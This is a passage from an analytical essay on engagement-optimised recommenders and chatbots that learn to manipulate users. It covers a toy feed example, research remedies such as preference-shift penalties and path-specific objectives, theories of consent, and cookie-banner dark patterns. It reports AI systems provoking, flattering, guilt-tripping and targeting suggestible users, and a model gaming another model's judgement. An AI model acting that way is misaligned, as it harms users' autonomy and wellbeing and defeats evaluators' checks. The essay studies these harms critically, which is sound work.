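0.6 + 0.75 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) ≈ 4.87

clicks, which is slightly worse than leaving them alone. Several other changes to the example have the same effect:

| Change to the example | Reward for provoking | Reward for leaving alone | Assumption it attacks |
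|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 5.0 | None |
| Changed users leave with probability 10% after each later post | 4.87 | 5.0 | People stay whatever the feed does to them |
| The feed counts only three posts | 1.35 | 1.5 | Later clicks count |
| Later posts score no more than the unchanged user's 0.5 | At most 4.6 | 5.0 | The new outlook counts as much as the old one |
| The feed pays a penalty above 1.6 for changing the user | Below 5.0 | 5.0 | Changing people is free |

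Researchers have developed versions of all of these, but have tested them mostly in simulation.

### Counting whether people come back

Rewarding retention discourages manipulation only if people leave when the service treats them badly, and only if the reward covers a long enough period to include the lost visits. With a 10% exit rate, provoking the user still increases the total reward over any horizon from four to nine posts. The lost visits outweigh the extra clicks only once the horizon reaches ten posts.

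Even over ten posts, the feed can beat both policies in the table by delaying provocation. Four ordinary posts, then two provocative ones, then four matching ones earn about 5.18, because the feed loses few clicks when a user leaves near the end. A reward with no fixed end removes this advantage. If the feed discounts later clicks by a constant factor γ, provoking this user doesn't increase its total reward at any value of γ.

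People can also penalise a platform without leaving it, by clicking less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who do this to keep recommendations from pulling them away from their original opinions. The platform did best when users kept clicking at a fixed rate, less well when they adapted, and worst when they stopped clicking altogether.

How strongly real users react to manipulation is uncertain. People who received manipulative farewells from companion chatbots said they were more likely to abandon the app, but saying so in an experiment is easier than leaving. The exit rate also has to rise enough to outweigh the extra clicks. A user's expected future clicks are roughly their click rate divided by their chance of leaving after each post. If ordinary users leave with probability 5% and provoked ones with 7%, a provoked user still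 produces more future clicks, about 10.7 against 10.

Some changes make people less likely to leave. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew more attached to a warm chatbot over a month even as its early appeal faded, and a reward for return visits would favour that attachment. Chai's engagement training raised both retention and conversation length, so the two measures may not be very independent.

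*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) studies retention as a reward in a toy society whose members repeatedly play a game with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Members try to swap a cheating neighbour for someone else, and the recommender picks the replacement. The model measures engagement by the number of swaps. Members swap most when the recommender always suggests cheats, because they keep trying to escape the neighbours it finds them, and least when it suggests cooperators, because satisfied members have no reason to swap.

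Platforms can get around that problem with satisfaction surveys, in which people say whether they are glad they saw something. Besides auditing Twitter, Milli and colleagues tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

However, by the time users answer a satisfaction survey, the feed has already changed them, and a user who has become angrier may be delighted with an angrier feed. Engagement measures have the same weakness. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still perform well on engagement.

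Surveys also miss people who have left. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news service whose users come back more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. A survey at that point would probably produce excellent scores because it would leave out the users who had gone.

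### A short horizon inside a longer one

A feed that counts only three posts gains nothing by provoking the user in the example. Such a limit can't prevent manipulation that increases clicks immediately, such as flattery, but it should at least rule out strategies that give up clicks now to get more later. Krueger and colleagues showed that even this is hard to guarantee.

In a very simple game, a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the score for the current move by half a point and raises the score for the next move by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per move, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always scores higher on the current move, so a learner with a horizon of one move should defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did.

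Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a learning system side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best-performing fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current move, but copies that happened to cooperate scored better and so were duplicated more often. In large populations, cooperation often took over. Selection among the copies had restored the long-term incentive that the short horizon was meant to remove.

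The same could happen to the feed in the example. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of it, each with a horizon of three, and keeps the version with the most clicks per user over ten posts. Any version that happens to provoke its users will beat those that don't, with 6.6 clicks per user to 5.0. A company's A/B tests can serve as this outer loop, so an engineer who inspects only the model's own reward will miss some of the behaviour that the tests select for.

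An outer loop isn't always necessary. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system with a one-step horizon and no selection kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had produced.

In the simulated news service, adding an outer loop of population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems that were more than 60% accurate, those with the outer loop changed users more than equally accurate systems without it. Less accurate systems didn't show this pattern, which suggests that only fairly capable ones could find the strategy of changing users' interests. The simulation isolates the effect of the outer loop, but it doesn't show how easily real users change, because it assumes that showing people a topic makes them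 more interested in it.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none of them stays in one copy long enough to benefit from a change it has made there. For a platform, this would mean regularly moving each model to a different group of users. Context swapping worked well in the simple games, with a few exceptions, but not in the news service.

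### Scoring clicks by the original user

If each later post in the example received only the score the unchanged user would have given it, the feed would gain nothing from changing the user, however far ahead it planned. Everitt and colleagues propose a reward of this kind, which also appears in the earlier paper by Carey and colleagues. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Recommending things the user likes still raises the reward, because it raises the predicted clicks. But changing the user's opinions does not, because the prediction depends on the opinions the user started with.

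Kasirzadeh and Evans thought this design might work for recommenders even though other remedies for reward tampering would not. It works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows how easily this can go wrong. Companies commonly fit such models to past behaviour, which includes people's reactions to earlier recommendations. If the records contain users who clicked on 75% of matching posts after seeing two provocative ones, a model fitted to whole histories will learn that pattern. It will then predict 6.6 clicks for the manipulative policy, which restores the incentive to manipulate.

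A model of the original user also goes out of date. Somebody who joined a video site at 15 doesn't want the same recommendations at 20. The company could refresh the model every month, but each refresh would include any changes the feed had caused. A system optimised over more than a month could then gain by changing users before the next refresh.

### Removing the motive without freezing the user

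Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a more general version of the same idea. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system acting on purpose could easily harm it. Users' preferences are their leading example. The designers don't write a reward for the delicate part. They calculate the value of each possible action *a* as

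E[*U* if the system takes *a*, with *Z* as it would be under the default ā]

where *U* is the total reward, *Z* the delicate part and ā a default action. In the diagram of incentives, this cuts every path from the system's decision through the user's preferences to the reward, so the control incentive disappears.

The default can come from a trusted policy, such as recommending at random. It can also be a rule for how preferences usually develop. Or it can be the user's current preferences, as in Everitt and colleagues' model of the original user.

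One of the experiments has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent is able to push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it values each route as though the person were still standing there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path. (Whether it should stop to help is outside the model.)

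A feed trained this way wouldn't provoke someone into caring about politics to get more clicks, but it would start showing them political posts if an election made them care. This ability to adapt is an advantage over a model that never updates.

The calculation is difficult in practice. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure how much of an action's effect travels along a particular path. The designer needs a simulation of users or strong assumptions about them.

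Removing the motive protects people only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that a system with no reason to change it is unlikely to damage it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the approach with Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty through good recommendations. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The drift continued because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics.

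Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found little lasting effect on hostility between parties, fit that view. Habits of use look less stable, since the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform had a lasting, unintended effect on late-night use.

### Penalising the change itself

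A penalty on preference shifts also covers side effects, because it applies whether or not the system had anything to gain from the shift. In the example, a single penalty of 1.6 cancels the gain over ten posts but is too small over thirty, when the gain is 6.6. A penalty of 0.25 for every post shown to a changed user would be enough to cancel the gain however many posts are shown.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed a penalty of this continuing kind. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer people's preferences and predict how these would develop under a new recommender. This allows a company to estimate the effect before launch. They then score each item a user picks in three ways and add the scores together:

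- by the user's preferences at that moment
- by the preferences the user had at the start
- by the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random

An item therefore scores well only if the user would have liked it without the recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, some of whose possible tastes made their choices more predictable and so more profitable. The table gives the scores for recommenders trained with the true model of how these users change:

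| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by its users' original standards. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, which seems like an understatement. Compared with the short-horizon system without a penalty, the loss is about 8%.

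The penalised systems were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sums are unsurprising. In the simulation, the method also worked when the company had to learn from its own records how users change, which is a more informative test. The long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, so a company that relied on the estimate would have chosen the right system but underestimated the problem.

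Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Their method also assumes that we know how preferences produce choices. Errors in that assumed rule made the predictions worse, though the predictions remained close to the best achievable.

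### Which changes are the system's doing, and which are welcome

The penalty depends on comparing the user with a hypothetical version of the same user without the recommender's influence. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the user with someone who could see everything available and had full control over how their own tastes developed. Since nobody can observe such a person, they use random recommendations as a substitute.

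A random feed still influences users, because it draws on the platform's catalogue. If half the catalogue is outrage, half of what a user sees will be outrage, and the comparison will treat the effect on the user as natural. Using the user's starting preferences as the baseline has the opposite fault, since it treats every change as suspect, even those that come with growing up. Carroll and colleagues combine the two baselines partly to hedge against these errors.

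Even with a perfect baseline, the harder problem is separating good changes from bad ones. The feed that leads someone to love chess earns the same 6.6 clicks as the feed that makes them angry, and a penalty that stops one also stops the other. To allow the chess but not the anger, somebody has to decide which changes are good, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be unethical to write such a ranking into a system. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

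A penalty for changing users' preferences can also create an incentive to preserve them, which Krueger and colleagues distinguish from having no incentive to change them. A feed that loses reward whenever users depart from a baseline could gain by hiding a good argument that might change their minds. This is a reason to prefer removing the incentive to change preferences, where preferences are stable enough for that to work. Platforms could ask users which changes they welcome, but it is unclear whether the answer they give before the change or after it should count.

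### Rewarding what is good for people

Designers could reward wellbeing itself instead of preferences. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, explores this with a simulated person who searches a grid for ways to meet the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five levels of need, from shelter through belonging to self-actualisation. Each square that meets a need has a *salience*, or how strongly it attracts the person, and a rate at which it satisfies the need. At first the two match, so the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying.

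An optimiser then redesigns the squares that provide belonging. When it maximises flourishing, measured by the number of needs met, engagement also rises because the person spends less time searching. When it maximises engagement, flourishing and engagement rise together at first, then diverge. The optimiser starts to fill the grid with squares that attract the person strongly but satisfy them slowly, so the person stays longer in each one and has less time for needs higher up the list.

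Lehman chose the rules of this world, and says the point holds even if Maslow's hierarchy isn't literally true. The result is still a useful warning about evidence, because a platform in the early part of that curve could truthfully report that engagement and wellbeing go together without learning what further optimisation would do. Milli and colleagues' finding that people slightly preferred Twitter's ranked feed overall is some evidence that engagement often matches what people want, but not that it will continue to as platforms optimise harder for it.

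The simulation can measure flourishing exactly, which nobody can do for real people. Lehman notes that psychologists, philosophers and doctors disagree about what flourishing is, and that a system trained to increase it could become paternalistic, overriding people's choices on statistical grounds. He suggests that language models could assess people's progress from what they write and do, without reducing it to one number. This would need a lot of care, because a model trained on another model's judgement can learn to game that judgement, as happened when Williams and colleagues tried to filter out harmful conversations.

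### What restraint costs a platform

If a remedy removed manipulation and nothing else, a platform would lose only the engagement that manipulation had brought in. In the ten-post example, that is 1.6 clicks out of 6.6, or 24%. A real feed would lose little if manipulation brought in a small share of its engagement. Actual remedies are less precise, so they also remove some harmless engagement.

The field evidence gives only a rough idea of how much use a platform would lose by manipulating users less. Luo and colleagues report that use drops by 20% to 50% after drastic changes, such as switching people to a chronological feed. That probably overstates the loss, because a chronological feed also removes the useful part of ranking, which is finding posts that people want to see. By contrast, X's new weights hardly changed the order of posts in Li and Gao's reconstruction, so changing the weights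 on different kinds of engagement may reduce use only slightly, partly because it barely changes the feed.

On El and Zou's simulated social media, a company that declined to train its models to win an audience would give up a 7.5% gain in engagement. Even a loss that small matters if the company's rivals won't accept it. In these contests, the more engaging message wins immediately, and the audience has no later chance to regret its choice. Carvalho's results are more hopeful. In a toy society, recommenders that maximised engagement generally left people worse off than recommenders designed to promote cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally left people better off than either engagement maximisers or no recommender.

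Competition could plausibly discourage or encourage manipulation, depending on when people choose a service. If they can recognise bad treatment and switch, a rival makes manipulation less profitable. In the ten-post example, a changed user who leaves with probability 5% after each later post is worth about 5.65 clicks to the manipulative feed, so provoking users still increases total clicks. If a decent alternative raises the exit rate to 10%, the figure falls to 4.87 and provoking them no longer increases the total. But if people choose on first impressions, a company that avoids manipulation is at a disadvantage. A company offering the cold version of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot would have had to keep its users for most of a month before the warm version's early advantage shrank, and many would presumably have tried a competitor by then.

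## Whether a person can validly consent to a learned influence

A platform that won't give up the engagement it gets from influencing users could ask them to consent to the influence. Consent can make an enormous moral difference, and is most of what distinguishes surgery from assault. But it makes this difference only under certain conditions, and people developed those conditions for cases where a doctor or researcher proposes a single, fairly well-understood procedure to a patient.

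### Four conditions of valid consent

For consent to be valid, medical and research ethics usually require that the person receives the relevant information (disclosure), grasps what it means for them (understanding), chooses without undue pressure and with a tolerable alternative (voluntariness), and can stop later (freedom to withdraw). A policy learned from engagement makes all four conditions harder to meet.

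*Disclosure* is difficult because the company may not know what it should disclose. X can publish the weight its ranking system gives a reply, but nobody can list everything its neural network has learned about a particular reader. OpenAI could hardly have warned people about GPT-4o's flattery when its own evaluations had not detected it.

Not knowing how an influence works need not invalidate consent to it. Patients consent to general anaesthesia although nobody fully understands how it works, because anaesthetists know a great deal about what happens to people who have it. A platform could likewise publish measured effects, such as how much sleep people lose after a month of use. But those measurements could soon be out of date, because a platform may retrain its recommender every day, whereas an anaesthetic stays the same between the trial and the operation. The effects may also differ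 widely between users. If a chatbot encouraged 2% of its users to relapse into addiction and gave everyone else sound advice, a label stating a 2% risk would be correct on average but would mislead every user, because each person's own risk would be either near zero or near certain.

*Understanding* may be weakest in the people the policy affects most. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that singled out users whose profiles described them as following suggestions without question. Such users will probably accept the terms of service without question too.

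Consent is also harder to establish when the influence changes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions cites the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, who argue that people have no rational basis for decisions that change the self. If valid consent required such a basis, nobody could validly agree to become a parent, so this standard is probably too high for a video app.

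*Voluntariness* requires an alternative that people could reasonably choose. Leaving an app is hard for someone whose friends and employer all use it. Refusing only the personalised ranking is easier, but it protects people less than they might expect. A company that has learned from millions of willing users how certain kinds of people behave can apply those patterns to a newcomer after a few clicks. And people who turn the ranking off will still see posts that others wrote to rank well in it.

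The request for consent is also part of the product. If a company tests several wordings and keeps the one that most people accept, accepting becomes another kind of engagement that the company has optimised for.

*Freedom to withdraw* assumes that stopping makes a difference. Leaving a feed ends the influence but not necessarily its results, such as the late-night use that outlasted the sleep reminders. The influence may also make a person less willing to leave. Someone who has come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants did, may not want to cancel even though they can do so at any time.

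### What exactly the user agrees to

People can agree to quite different things when they click "accept":

| What the user agrees to | How a company might put it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | "We record what you watch" | What the company will do with the record |
| Personalisation | "We choose videos for you" | What the choices are meant to achieve |
| A stated goal | "We maximise your time here" | How the system will pursue the goal |
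| A particular tactic | "Your companion will act hurt when you say goodbye" | What the system will try next |

Agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the next. For example, a patient who lets a hospital keep her records hasn't agreed to an operation.

The system's goal is probably the most useful single thing a platform could tell people, because the reward explains so much of what the system learns to do. But people who agree to a goal haven't agreed to every way of reaching it, just as a runner who hires a coach to make her faster hasn't agreed to let him secretly drug her.

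General consent to being influenced can stay current as a platform's tactics change, but it is too broad to authorise much. Consent to particular tactics would fix this, but it would soon be out of date because a learning system can find tactics that nobody listed, vary them from person to person and drop them when they stop working.

Some tactics would also stop working if the company described them. A companion chatbot's guilt trip would presumably lose some of its force if a caption explained that it keeps people in the app. People disagree about whether the guilt trip would still be manipulation with the caption.

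### Can people be manipulated knowingly?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* explains that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's vulnerabilities as decision-makers. If manipulation has to be hidden, then full disclosure makes consent possible and also means the influence is no longer manipulation, though it may be equally objectionable.

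The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't think manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, holding that we can be manipulated even when we are aware of it and know how it works. Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, and defines it as careless influence. That definition fits an engagement reward rather well, since a click counts the same however the system obtained it.

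A gambler who has read everything about slot machines knows the odds and knows that the near misses are there to keep him playing. He sits down at nine, intending to lose no more than £50, and gets up at three, having lost £400. If manipulation must be hidden, the casino did not manipulate him. One could reply that the machine's workings were hidden in another sense, because he couldn't keep them in mind while the reels were spinning. But the main practical attraction of the hidden-influence view was that telling people about a tactic in advance removes the manipulation, and on this reading it no longer does.

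Benn and Lazar's position fits the gambler's case better, because many weaknesses, such as procrastination, persist after people learn about them.

Exposure therapy bypasses a patient's reasoning about as thoroughly as a slot machine bypasses a gambler's, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A patient who is afraid of spiders, for example, may already know that the ones in her house are harmless, so her therapist doesn't argue with her. He has her sit a little closer to a spider each week until the fear fades.

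The gambler and the patient both know what is happening to them. The patient wants to lose her fear, chose this way of doing it, and can stop the session whenever she likes. Her reasoning plays little part during the exercise, but she used it to choose the exercise. The gambler, by contrast, had decided on a limit of £50, and the machine made its money by getting him to exceed it.

Permission therefore seems to matter more than awareness. Ashton and Franklin suggest as much when they say that manipulation, unlike self-development, lacks the target's permission. People can even permit influence whose workings stay hidden. The audience at a magic show agrees to be fooled by tricks it can't identify. That blanket permission is reasonable because the deception ends with the show and the audience loses no more than the price of the ticket. Users of a feed trained on engagement would have to give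 equally broad permission, but for influence with no fixed end and no agreed limit on what they could lose.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. If so, a person might validly consent to a manipulative influence, and a regulator who finds a manipulative tactic in an app couldn't conclude from that alone that the app's users were incapable of agreeing to it.

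### When the influence changes the judge

The patient judges her therapy by the same standard before and after, because she wanted to lose her fear all along. Other kinds of influence change the standard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

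In the second version of the story, the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly content about it, though her earlier self would have been horrified. If the company now asks whether she consents to how the assistant has treated her, she will sincerely say yes.

Paul and Sunstein, whose view Carroll and colleagues summarise, would call a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Alice's assistant passes that test, as would any system that changed people thoroughly enough. Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, in which the person has to agree both before and after that the nudge was beneficial. Carroll and colleagues extend this idea to everything a system does over time. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

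EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where θ is any state of mind the person could reach, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected value of everything that happens, as the person would judge it in state θ. In effect, every version of the person that the system could bring about has a veto, including versions that never come to exist.

This test protects Bob, whom a feed could turn into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob vetoes the change. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana values each nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her judgements over three steps are as follows:

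| Who judges | Three nudges | Left alone three times |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −300 | 30 |
| Energised Diana | 300 | −300 |

When Diana is tired, she vetoes the nudges, so the trainer must do nothing. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge her. But the numbers in Bob's case are exactly the same, so a rule that uses only these numbers can't both protect Bob and help Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts that the model leaves out, and that somebody has to make a moral judgement about them.

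Counting only the earlier self's agreement is also a mistake. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he finds that he hates the life. If only his original wishes count, the assistant should keep him working as a poet indefinitely. This is a good argument for letting people withdraw their consent.

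Asking people to renew their consent regularly may not protect them, because a system's influence can change what they are willing to consent to. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss retraining a system on people's latest preferences. In their example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may say that he wants to stay one. If so, he would sincerely renew his consent each time he was asked.

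### Asking people how they want to change

These tests use each version of a person's opinions of nudges, posts or poems. They don't directly measure how the person would like to change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. This matters in the earlier example of the feed that leads someone to love chess. The original user may veto the two introductory videos if their only relevant opinion is that the videos are dull. But if asked about coming to love chess, they would probably say that it sounded nice.

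Ashton and Franklin argue that technical remedies for preference manipulation, including penalties on preference shifts, fail because they ignore *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A recommender can wrong people by changing them against such wishes, but also by keeping them from outgrowing tastes they hope to leave behind.

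People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these wishes *preference-change preferences*. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious methods of changing preferences interfere with autonomy, because people who don't know about the process can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while induced addiction is not. For example, someone might come to love chess just as much through lessons as through an app that quietly stopped showing them anything else, but only after the lessons could they correctly explain why they love it.

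Ashton and Franklin propose *preference-change consent*. A system that understood how a recommendation would change someone would ask them before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's contents. This would be difficult. The method of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues for predicting such changes has been tried only on simulated users. Film ratings only describe the film and leave viewers to work out how it will affect them.

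The same paper more modestly suggests showing people the preferences the system has inferred about them. A user whose history implies a passion for 1970s musicals could correct this, and the system could treat the viewing as an anomaly. This might stop a feed from giving someone a new taste because of a few accidental clicks, though it wouldn't reveal a tactic.

Ashton and Franklin point out a loophole in their own proposal. A recommender could change people's meta-preferences first, and would then have permission for whatever it did next. They note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Seeing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not whether they want to be healthy. How easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences is unknown, but Alice's assistant changed something very like a wish to be healthy just by reassuring her.

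Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George thinks we can still judge whether people are better off after their second-order preferences change, as long as these don't change together with their first-order ones. This suggests that if people come to want more of an app and, over the same months, come to approve of wanting it, their approval is weaker evidence than it looks. This pattern doesn't prove manipulation, though, because people who fall in love with chess follow it too.

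### Why consent is still worth having

People often knowingly give others power over them, as when they hire a coach to shout at them, hand their cigarettes to a friend or install an app that locks their phone at eleven. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such arrangements, and Carroll and colleagues compare the outside enforcer to an AI system that tries to serve a person's wishes over time. Alice's original request was such an arrangement, and an assistant that refused it because she might later change her mind would be no use to her.

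Self-binding, where a user limits their own later choices, conflicts with the freedom to withdraw consent. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system, unlike a person with a weak will, can credibly commit to a plan, as long as the user can't switch it off. A delay might be a fair compromise. A user who had set a ban on fast food could cancel it at any time, but the cancellation would take effect the next day.

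*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that paternalistic coercion shares two faults with manipulation. Both fail to respect people's autonomy, and both replace people's own choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives. An official who banned Diana's trainer for her own good would be open to both objections.

The argument from knowledge supports only part of the case for consent, however. Diana knows better than any official whether she wants to exercise, which is a good reason to let her choose the aim. But the company knows more than she does about what its last thousand experiments showed about people like her, so we shouldn't assume that she can assess its methods.

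Outsiders also cannot avoid asking a person by working out what that person would want under ideal conditions, such as full information and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues observe that which conditions count as ideal depends on the person's meta-preferences. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, not in calm reflection.

Refusals can also reveal objections that engagement figures miss. Suppose a company asks 1,000 users whether it may rank posts to keep them on the site longer, and 700 decline. Those 700 might click as much as everybody else, so the company would not have seen their objection in its engagement figures. Franklin and colleagues warn that phrasing affects how people state their preferences, so the exact figure wouldn't mean much, but a large majority against would be hard to attribute to phrasing alone. The 300 who agreed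 would at least know what the system was for and could complain if it departed from that purpose.

### What valid consent would look like

Consent that met most of these objections would resemble hiring a coach more than accepting terms of service. The user would choose an aim and say how they were willing to change to reach it, for example by coming to enjoy exercise. Since nobody can list every tactic in advance, the permission would cover any method within stated limits, such as no false statements, no attempts to stop the user from leaving and no more than an hour of use a day. The company would measure the effects on different kinds of user, including the most suggestible, and ask for consent again if retraining changed those effects.

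The company would also have to keep the request for consent separate from the optimisation. If agreement raised the system's reward, training would favour whatever made people agree. People who don't tune the product should therefore write the request, and the answers should stay out of the training data. Users who refuse should still get the basic service.

Because the influence may change how the user judges it, the company could ask the user at the outset which changes they would welcome and keep a record of the answers. After some months, the user would take a few weeks away from the service, then compare the record with how they had actually changed. The influence would continue only if the original record allowed for the changes and the user still approved of them. However, the break helps only if the effects fade, and the record covers only changes the user could foresee. A user who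 no longer agrees with their old answers may have matured or may have been manipulated, and no questionnaire can reliably distinguish the two. In that case, it is safer to stop the influence without trying to reverse its effects.

A language tutor or an app for exposure therapy could probably get valid consent, because its users have a goal and can tell whether they are getting closer to it. A general feed trained on engagement has no such goal. It may lead one person to chess and another to conspiracy theories, depending on what each clicks. Its operator could only ask for permission to change people in whatever way keeps them on the site, and few people could know what they were agreeing to.

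## What consent and opt-out rules have done in practice

Even if the operator of the ten-post feed asks for permission and provokes only the users who agree, the system learns the same policy as before, because provoking each of them still yields 6.6 clicks, compared with 5.0 for leaving them alone. Consent only limits how many people are exposed to that policy, and the most suggestible users may be the quickest to agree.

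Every yes is now worth 1.6 clicks to the company. Say that a plain screen gets 40% of users to agree and a more pressing one gets 70%. The average reward per user is then

plain screen: 0.4 × 6.6 + 0.6 × 5.0 = 5.64

pressing screen: 0.7 × 6.6 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 6.12

To gain as much with the plain consent screen, the company would have to make the ordinary feed 16% more engaging for everyone who refuses, which is much harder than rewording the screen.

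### What a reject button is worth

Experiments on cookie notices have produced effects almost as large as a 30-percentage-point jump. These pop-ups, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, spread across Europe after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Accepting cookies is a smaller matter than accepting a feed that may change you, but in both cases the company that profits from a yes also designs the consent screen.

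Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the consent notices that 680 popular UK websites had bought from the five main suppliers. Only 11.8% met the researchers' reading of the minimum legal requirements. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls on that page lowered it by 8 to 20. Showing the notice as a banner rather than blocking the whole page made no difference. In the ten-post example, a 22-point rise in consent would add about 0.35 clicks per user.

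In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, varying the notices' position, choices and wording. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and nudges such as preselected options had a large effect. The researchers concluded that if every option started switched off, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to third-party cookies.

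Later experiments broadly support the view that design matters, though they differ on which designs matter. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomised the cookie banners people saw while browsing. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose. But when the banner showed all the options fairly, people still accepted all cookies more than half the time.

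The agreement rates of "more than half" and "fewer than one in a thousand" differ so widely because agreeing took much more work in the second case. Under a fair banner, people can accept or refuse with one click. When every option starts switched off, accepting means switching options on individually, which hardly anyone will do to benefit an advertiser. Many people in the 2025 experiment dismissed the banner without choosing anything, so the site's default applied to them. A regulator who sets the default therefore comes close to choosing the result, and a very low agreement rate is no better evidence of what people want than a very high one.

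*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 3,947 people in France, found that the design of earlier banners affected people's later choices, even on a neutral banner. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company that uses a banner to push people to accept cookies will keep benefiting for a while after it switches to a fair one. A banner highlighting the *decline* button also had a substantial effect, so designers can push people in either direction.

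### Four versions of Meta's question

Under the GDPR, consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. For years Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that it didn't need consent for personalised advertising because the ads were part of its contract with users. Ireland's data protection regulator accepted that the law did not require consent.

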